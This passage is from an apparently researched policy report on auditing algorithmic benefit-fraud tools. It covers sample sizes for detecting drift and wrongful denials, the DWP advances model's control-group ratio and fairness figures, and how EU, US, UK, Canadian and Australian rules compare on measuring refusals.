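The tolerance is the increase the agency is willing to ignore. It keeps the test from reacting to harmless changes but slows detection. Suppose 310 audits at launch put the wrongful share at 31%, with an upper limit of 36%. With a tolerance of three points, the agency gets a warning once the lower limit of the current estimate passes 39%. If the true share is now 42%, that takes at least 1,000 audits, compared with at least 260 with no tolerance.

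The method works even if the error rate keeps changing, but it then tests the average error rate since monitoring began, so it can miss a bad month that follows two good years. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step to find out when a change occurred. An agency can also use a fixed limit instead of the comparison, which suits a stopping rule. The outcomes have to come from audits or other reliable checks, because a test that uses reviewers' own decisions will repeat their mistakes.

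### Why small groups need more audits

An overall audit can miss a serious problem in a small group. If one denial in ten involves a claimant who needs an interpreter, 150 random audits will include only about 15 of these claimants. The margin of error for them would be 23 percentage points, too wide to detect a rise from 31% to 42%. To detect that rise, the agency needs about 150 audits from that group alone.

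Testing many groups also makes a false alarm more likely. With ten groups and a 5% risk for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. To bring the overall risk back to about 5%, the agency must set a stricter standard for each group, which raises the number of audits needed to 250 per group. That is 2,500 in total, more than the 1,864 denials the agency makes after drift. The agency could audit every denial in the smallest groups, combine several years or merge similar groups.

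Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate how many cases it takes to certify that an AI system's error rate is below a limit. They consider systems that act only when they are confident enough, such as content filters. Suppose the limit is 10% and the true rate is 5%. A tester needs 179 cases to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that one group is under the limit. Covering fifty groups at once takes 450 cases in each. If the true rate is 9% instead, it takes 13,407 in each.

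Being close to the limit therefore matters much more than having many groups. An agency that expects 31% of its denials to be wrongful would struggle to prove that it meets a 32% limit.

### What an audit can't tell the agency

The wrongful share of denials can rise for several reasons, and sometimes it rises when no more people are wrongly denied.

| | Denials | Wrongful share | Wrongful denials |
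|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 1,570 | 31% | 490 |
| Drift raises the false positive rate to 8% | 1,864 | 42% | 784 |
| Reviewers uphold 20% of false flags instead of 10% | 2,060 | 48% | 980 |
| Fraudsters imitate honest claims | 1,210 | 40% | 490 |

When fraudsters imitate honest claims, the agency makes fewer justified denials, so the same 490 wrongful denials become a larger share of the total. The agency should therefore multiply that share by the number of denials to check whether the number of wrongful denials has risen too. If it has, the agency can use its test cases to separate drift from automation bias. If reviewers uphold false flags in the tests as often as before, the tool is probably producing more false flags, which suggests drift. If they uphold more of them, the reviewers have changed, which suggests automation bias.

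An audit of denials also misses people who lost money during a review that cleared them, and people who gave up before getting a decision. The agency can count suspended payments and abandoned claims, and contact a sample of the people affected.

### The Universal Credit advances model

DWP's reviewers can't defer to the model's score, because they don't see it or know which requests are control cases. Their refusal rate for requests the model scores as high risk is 2.9 times their rate for the random control sample, and DWP uses this ratio to measure how well the model works.

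DWP says the control sample combines random low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". It may mean that it picks the same fraction of each kind, which would make the sample representative of all requests. It can't mean that half the sample is low-risk and half is high-risk, because the sample's refusal rate would then be at least half that of the high-risk requests, and the ratio of the high-risk rate to the sample's rate could not exceed 2.

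If so, the ratio also implies that the model's sensitivity is roughly 2.9 times the share of requests it flags. A model that flagged 1% of requests would catch about 3% of those that reviewers would refuse, and one that flagged 10% would catch about 29%. DWP withholds the scale of the model's use, so outsiders can't estimate its sensitivity this way.

The control group would show whether the model had become useless, because the ratio would then fall towards 1. But the ratio also depends on the reviewers' accuracy, as the table shows for the invented fraud tool. In this example, 2% of all claims are improper and 20% of the tool's flags are correct. Reviewers refuse 90% of improper claims throughout.

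| Share of proper claims that reviewers refuse | Refused among flagged claims | Refused in a random sample | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 1.8% | 10 |
| 10% | 26% | 11.6% | 2.2 |
| 40% | 50% | 41% | 1.2 |

The software is identical in each row, so a ratio of 2.9 could come from a mediocre model with careful reviewers or a much better model with careless ones. If the ratio fell next year, DWP couldn't tell from this figure alone whether the model had drifted or its staff had started refusing honest people more often.

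The same difficulty affects DWP's fairness figures. For the year to March 2025, DWP compared how often the model referred people in different groups to a reviewer, and how often the reviewer then refused them. The comparison group was people aged 35 to 44 for age, and UK nationals for nationality.

| Group | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood of refusal after referral |
|---|---|---|
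| 16 to 24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| 25 to 34 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| 45 to 54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| 55 to 65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| 66 and over | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

People under 35 were more likely to be referred, but reviewers also refused more of them, so DWP regards those results as consistent. Among people aged 45 and over, the model referred a larger share and reviewers refused a smaller share. Trendall's account puts the problem at 35 and over, but people aged 35 to 44 are the comparison group. People aged 55 to 65 were more than 2.8 times as likely as the comparison group to face a check that ended in approval. The figure for those aged 66 and over is much less reliable because they made up only 0.1% of the data.

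The nationality result is harder to interpret. Reviewers refused about the same share of referred requests from both groups. This would happen if the model had correctly found more fraud among requests from non-UK nationals, but also if its flags were less accurate for that group and reviewers were harsher towards them. Suppose the model refers 100 requests from each group, and 20 of those from UK nationals and 12 of those from non-UK nationals are improper. Reviewers refuse 90% of the improper requests. If they also refuse 10% of the proper requests from UK nationals and 17% of those from non-UK nationals, they refuse about 26 requests from each group. Only independent checks on the refusals could show which explanation is right.

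IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that the UK's watchdog for the rights of EU citizens closed an inquiry in August after DWP showed it classified information. The watchdog was satisfied that the model does not use nationality "or similar" as a risk factor. This rules out one cause of the disparity, but a model can still refer far more foreign nationals if it relies on details that are more common among them, such as a short record of work in Britain.

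Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal DWP assessment from February 2024 that found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP planned to repeat the assessment every quarter and decide each time whether to keep using the model. It announced that it would retrain the model in July 2025, 17 months after the first assessment.

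According to its public record, DWP retrains the model if performance falls significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities. The record doesn't give a figure for either condition. It also shows that the model learns from the outcomes of past advances. Retraining on reviewers' past refusals could make the model better at predicting what reviewers will do without making it better at finding fraud.

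The financial case for the model is modest. Peter Schofield, then DWP's top civil servant, told Parliament that it had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 refused requests (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, 2025). Trendall reports that DWP has not disclosed what the model costs to run. Schofield argued that the department's controls as a whole had prevented much more fraud indirectly, which is plausible, since fraudsters may stop trying once they expect checks. But DWP estimated fraud in advances at £20 million to £85 million in 2021-22 and £0 to £60 million in 2024-25, and these ranges overlap too much to show the model's contribution.

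If a tenth of the 7,000 refusals were wrong, 700 eligible people went without an advance, and the money they should have received counts as part of the saving. Schofield acknowledged that DWP has no formal random enquiry programme to measure how many requests for advances are fraudulent. So although its control group is a random sample of requests, it does not serve as a random audit. A fraudster who gets past both the model and the reviewer counts as an honest claimant, so successful gaming can leave the figures unchanged.

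DWP has since reassessed the model. Its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July, which Parliament's Public Accounts Committee published on 3 September, is about the model's effectiveness. A higher ratio after retraining would be good evidence of improvement only if someone had checked the refusals independently.

In October, an MP asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, and what proportion staff had upheld. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and she gave no figures. The advances model may fall outside that wording because it sends requests to staff for review before payment, not to fraud investigators.

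DWP could fill the main gap cheaply. People can apply again after a refusal, so DWP could count how many refused applicants later received an advance for the same claim. Some of them may have corrected a real problem before reapplying, but the count would help DWP find refusals to check. It could also have independent staff re-examine 150 of the roughly 2,300 requests that reviewers refuse each year after the model refers them. If the staff found no mistakes, DWP could be 95% confident that no more than about 2% of those refusals were wrong.

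## What checks do governments require, and do agencies carry them out?

Most rules on automated decisions require an agency to assess a tool's risks, describe it publicly and keep an official involved. The general AI laws and policies compared here don't require agencies to measure how many eligible people they refuse, although some older American rules require this for particular benefits. Auditors and parliamentary committees that have checked have found gaps in registers, late publication and too little work on officials' own errors.

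### The EU's AI Act

The Act treats a tool that evaluates eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, which creates duties for both the provider that supplies it and the agency that uses it. These duties were to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were delayed.

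A tool already in use by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but public authorities' tools must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that launches a tool in November 2027 could use it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) reported that critics had warned, before the text was final, that the exemption would encourage companies to launch their riskiest systems early.

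The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of what the Act covers and exempts. A tool that flags applications for possible fraud is high-risk even if a case handler makes the decision, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. Software that only summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits is exempt, on the grounds that the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports.

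That exemption relies on the check that VA raters admitted they risked skipping. VA's software also assesses whether the evidence is sufficient, so a European equivalent might count as high-risk. A tool that only summarized the evidence might be exempt, but it could miss just as many documents. The exemption could still change, since the Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in November, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

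The Act may not cover the simplest tools, because its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote. Robodebt's income averaging could fit that description.

The Act mentions automation bias by name. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply a high-risk tool so that its overseers can override it, stop it and stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. A warning in a training course might satisfy the awareness requirement even if officials went on upholding 40% of false flags. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty focuses too much on providers, neglects design and working context as causes of the bias, and will be hard to enforce. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems, not for benefit refusals.

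The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the agency itself to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers the power and knowledge needed for effective oversight, but the article sets no minimum time per case and doesn't require a test with false flags.

For drift, the European Commission's *Article 15* requires appropriate accuracy throughout a tool's life and requires providers to declare their accuracy measures. It doesn't specify which measures, so a provider could choose overall accuracy, which reveals little about wrongful denials. Article 15 also requires providers to limit feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after launch. This requirement might not cover a model that staff retrain once a year on past refusals, although the model can reproduce mistakes in those refusals.

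Providers must also collect and analyse data on a tool's performance for as long as it is in use, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 72*. Some of this data may come from agencies, and if an agency records only its reviewers' decisions, the provider will be monitoring those decisions, including the wrong ones. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that providers no longer have to follow a Commission template for their monitoring plans.

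Under the Act's strongest duty, an agency must suspend a tool if it has reason to think the tool endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and must inform the provider and the regulator without undue delay. But an agency that never re-examines its refusals may never have reason to suspect such a danger. Agencies must also keep the tool's logs for at least six months, which may be too short for a claimant whose appeal takes a year.

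The EU AI Act treats gaming mainly as a security problem. Providers must guard against people who corrupt training data or design inputs to fool a model. Article 15 does not specifically protect honest claimants when an agency responds to gaming by flagging more of them.

Public bodies should also assess how a high-risk tool would affect fundamental rights before they use it, according to the European Commission's *Recital 96*. The assessment could include a trial of human review, but it could instead consist of assurances like those the Dutch municipality gave about Avola's error rate.

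Until 2027, claimants in the EU will depend more on data protection law, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A claimant could argue the same about a benefit office's automated flags if staff almost always follow them, but would need figures showing how often they do.

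### American rules, old and new

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies a year to adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including tools that decide benefit claims. The safeguards include testing before launch, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, staff training and a way to appeal. An agency has to stop using a tool that can't meet them, unless a senior official grants a waiver. Agencies choose their own performance measures, and the memorandum doesn't bind the states, which run Medicaid, food aid and unemployment insurance.

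In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that the US Constitution requires states to give people on welfare notice, reasons and a hearing before stopping their payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing, after weighing the claimant's interest, the risk of a mistaken decision and the government's costs. Neither ruling requires agencies to measure their rate of wrongful denials, although that rate would be strong evidence about the risk of mistakes. A hearing also can't help someone who never receives the notice.

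The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 covers many of the matches that federal agencies make between sets of records to check eligibility for federal benefits. Before an agency suspends, cuts or refuses a payment because of a match, it must usually verify the information independently, tell the person what it found and give them time to reply. For income, it must verify the amount, whether the person had access to the money and when they had it. An Australian law like this would have ruled out Robodebt's method, which never established when people had earned their money.

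HMRC's travel match would also have failed this test, because staff suspended payments before checking payroll records. Britain's new bank checks come closer to the American rule, since DWP says a bank's flag alone can't determine a person's entitlement. The American law is less useful against a risk score, because an official can verify that someone earned $800 in March but not a prediction that they are likely to commit fraud.

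The US also requires audits of refusals, such as the food-aid checks described earlier. For unemployment insurance, each state has to investigate about 450 refused claims a year, divided equally among three kinds of refusal. The 150 or so claims of each kind are roughly enough to detect the rise in wrongful denials in the earlier drift example. These programmes predate the current AI rules and apply whether a person or a computer made the mistake. To learn whether a tool was responsible, a state would also have to record which refusals began with a flag.

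### Britain, Canada and Australia

British data protection law used to forbid most significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows many of them if the organisation tells people about the decision, lets them challenge it and offers human review. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health records, which matters for disability benefits. These rules don't apply where an official is meaningfully involved, so departments have a reason to show that their reviewers do more than confirm flags. The Act doesn't require departments to measure how often reviewers catch false flags.

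British equality law can require public bodies to test software for bias. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken its equality duty by not doing enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The same duty applies to benefit agencies. The government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mainly requires disclosure. Central departments must publish a record of what a tool does, what data it uses and what role people play, but they can choose how to describe its performance.

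Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. Departments fill out a scored questionnaire that assigns each tool one of four impact levels, and a person must make the final decision at the top two levels. Departments must also test for bias before launch, monitor the results for unintended outcomes and publish information on how well the tool works. Wrongful denials would be one such outcome, so the monitoring requirement comes closer than most general rules to making departments look for them. The directive doesn't require departments to re-examine a random sample of refusals, and it doesn't cover the provinces, which run most welfare payments.

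In Australia, the royal commission on Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. The government accepted its recommendations, some only in principle, and began consulting on a framework in late 2024. Smaller changes have come faster. A policy introduced in September 2024 required federal agencies to name an official accountable for AI and publish a statement about how they use it. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must also describe the kinds of significant decisions that software makes or substantially helps to make, though such a general description would not have told people affected by Robodebt that income averaging had created their debts.

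| Rule | Measure wrongful denials? | Test whether reviewers catch errors? | Stop a failing tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | No, only accuracy in general | No, but overseers need training and authority | Yes, if the agency suspects a risk |
| US memorandum on federal AI | No, only performance in general | No, but staff need training | Yes, if it can't meet the safeguards |
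| *Goldberg v. Kelly* | No | No, but the claimant gets a hearing | No |
| Computer Matching Act | No | No, but staff must verify each match | No |
| US audits of refused claims | Yes, for food aid and unemployment insurance | Indirectly, through the final decision | No |
| UK data protection law | No | No, but human involvement must be meaningful | Only if the regulator intervenes |
| UK transparency standard | No | No | No |
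| Canada's directive | No, only unintended outcomes in general | No | No fixed trigger |
| Australia's disclosure rules | No | No | No |

### What auditors and committees have found

The UK made its transparency standard mandatory for departments in February 2024. Almost a year later the public register held only 33 records, as Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained in March 2025. DWP has since published a record for its advances model.

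A complete register may still show little about wrongful denials. The Dutch municipality studied by de Troya and colleagues lists 18 tools in use, including Avola, with details of the data, the laws behind it and how to complain. Municipal staff, ombudsmen and campaigners who mapped the system together identified dangers that the register had not shown, including wrongful refusals, declining performance and decisions that claimants couldn't contest. Rotterdam's auditors concluded in 2024 that it was unclear whom their city's register was meant to inform. But registers can help by making an agency find out what software it has, which one researcher described as a "meaningful box-ticking exercise".

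American inventories have a similar weakness. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, told VA to add missing information to its AI inventory, and VA did so in 2025. In *VA Disability Benefits*, GAO's chief scientist told a House subcommittee that VA had listed 40 uses of AI in 2023, 229 in 2024 and 367 in December 2025 (Thomas, 2026). VA had also carried out 28 of GAO's 43 recommendations on disability compensation since 2021, but most of those concerned matters such as training and medical examinations, so they are a poor measure of how well VA checks its software.

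Thomas also said VA expects generative AI to help with "preliminary adjudication" of disability claims. VA therefore plans to give software a larger role before it has shown how often its existing summaries cause a wrongful denial. Thomas said VA could use GAO's framework for checking AI systems.

In Britain, DWP was slow to publish evidence about the fairness of its advances model. According to the Public Law Project, the Public Accounts Committee concluded that DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". The department promised to publish its fairness analyses in its accounts for 2023-24. It released a redacted analysis after a freedom of information request and published a fuller assessment in July 2025.

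The redacted analysis, from February 2024, left out race, sex, sexual orientation and religion. Computer Weekly reports that DWP had no immediate concerns about these groups because its safeguards, including a human decision, applied to everyone. This assumes that the human check works equally well for everyone, which a fairness analysis should test. In its July 2025 assessment, DWP concluded that it was "reasonable and proportionate" to keep using the model while retraining it. DWP was judging its own tool, and no law limited how large the disparities could be.

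The Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* reported in February 2026 that DWP's work on the causes of fraud and error had concentrated on claimants instead of officials, even though underpayments through official error had risen from £1.1 billion to £1.2 billion in a year. Because of flawed guidance, DWP had also wrongly recorded 26,000 carers as overpaid and pursued some of them for debts. Finding everyone affected will mean reviewing 200,000 cases over about two years. Regular audits of debts could have revealed this mistake sooner, although software didn't cause it. The committee also asked DWP to report each year on how often it uses its new powers to check bank accounts and what effect they have.

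The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*, published in October, was more favourable. It examined six small projects and found that the department tests and refines ideas before introducing them widely. One model predicts which child maintenance payments are likely to break down so that staff can step in. DWP estimates that the model keeps 715 more cases a month out of arrears. This is good evidence that DWP can run careful trials. However, a false alarm from that model only leads to an unnecessary offer of help, which is less harmful than losing income because of a false fraud flag.

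### The trial of AI for Universal Credit reviews

DWP confirmed in November 2026 that it was testing a machine-learning model to choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews, which check whether people already on Universal Credit are receiving the right amount. According to IBTimes UK, DWP says that staff will always make the decisions, that the trial follows the department's existing safeguards and equality standards, and that vulnerable claimants will have support. DWP will keep some of the selection criteria confidential. It credits the reviews with saving £1.7 billion so far.

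The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, objects that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and foreign nationals, and that a model trained on past cases could do the same. It also objects to the reviews themselves. Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP* reports the group's finding that DWP rechecks more than a million Universal Credit awards a year. Claimants have 14 days to supply evidence, sometimes including years-old documents, or risk losing their benefit.

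DWP's main safeguard is that a person makes the decision, but this doesn't address this objection, because claimants face the burden of proof and a deadline as soon as the model selects their claim. The lab wants DWP to review each person at most once a year, explain why it chose them and ask for fewer documents. These changes would protect people whether software or staff selected them.

A good model could also help claimants. If DWP does a million reviews a year and 21% find errors, 790,000 people go through a review that finds nothing. If the model raised the share to 30%, DWP could find the same 210,000 errors with 700,000 reviews, and 300,000 fewer people would be reviewed. If DWP kept doing a million reviews, it would find more errors, but 700,000 people would still go through a review that finds nothing.

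The share of reviews that find an error could also rise if the model selected more people who struggle with paperwork and DWP counted every payment it stopped after a missed deadline as a correct result. The model would then appear to improve even if it hadn't. To guard against this, DWP could run the 14-day process on a random control group and have independent staff re-examine some of the payments it stopped, both in that group and among the people the model selected. DWP doesn't mention such a check in its stated safeguards.

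There is little independent evidence on the reviews. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) published the first empirical study, *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, based on interviews with 22 claimants. They say it raises significant questions about whether the process can stay fair as millions of people go through it. A sample this small can show how a review goes wrong, but not how often. DWP is extending similar reviews to Pension Credit, which tops up the incomes of poorer pensioners.

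### Why agencies say they can't do more

Agencies that withhold information about their tools most often cite the risk of fraud. DWP gave this reason for redacting parts of the fairness analysis and keeping some review criteria confidential. Even where that risk justifies secrecy, it is no reason to avoid measuring errors internally.

A lack of data is a more serious obstacle. DWP doesn't hold enough information on some protected characteristics, such as religion, to compare how its tools treat each group. Collecting it from everyone would be intrusive, and claimants might fear that their answers would affect their payments. An agency could instead ask people in its random audits to provide the information voluntarily. The July 2026 amendments to the EU's AI Act allow more organisations to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards.

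The other common reason is that checks are burdensome. The European Union justified its amendments partly by saying that compliance had proved more burdensome than expected. The National Audit Office accepts that DWP has less room to experiment than other organisations because millions of people need their payments on time. Still, the audit of 150 denials described earlier would take about 600 hours, a small amount of work for a department that plans to put 2,000 more anti-fraud specialists in its job centres. Publishing results can also save work. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* says that releasing figures can reduce the number of parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests the department has to answer.

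Agencies also have an unstated financial reason not to carry out checks. DWP has said that cutting overpayments from 3.3% of benefit spending to 2.8% by 2028-29 would be "impressive", and the government expects to save £14.6 billion over five years by tackling fraud, error and debt. An audit that finds wrongly refused claimants does not reduce overpayments, and the department then has to pay them what it owes.
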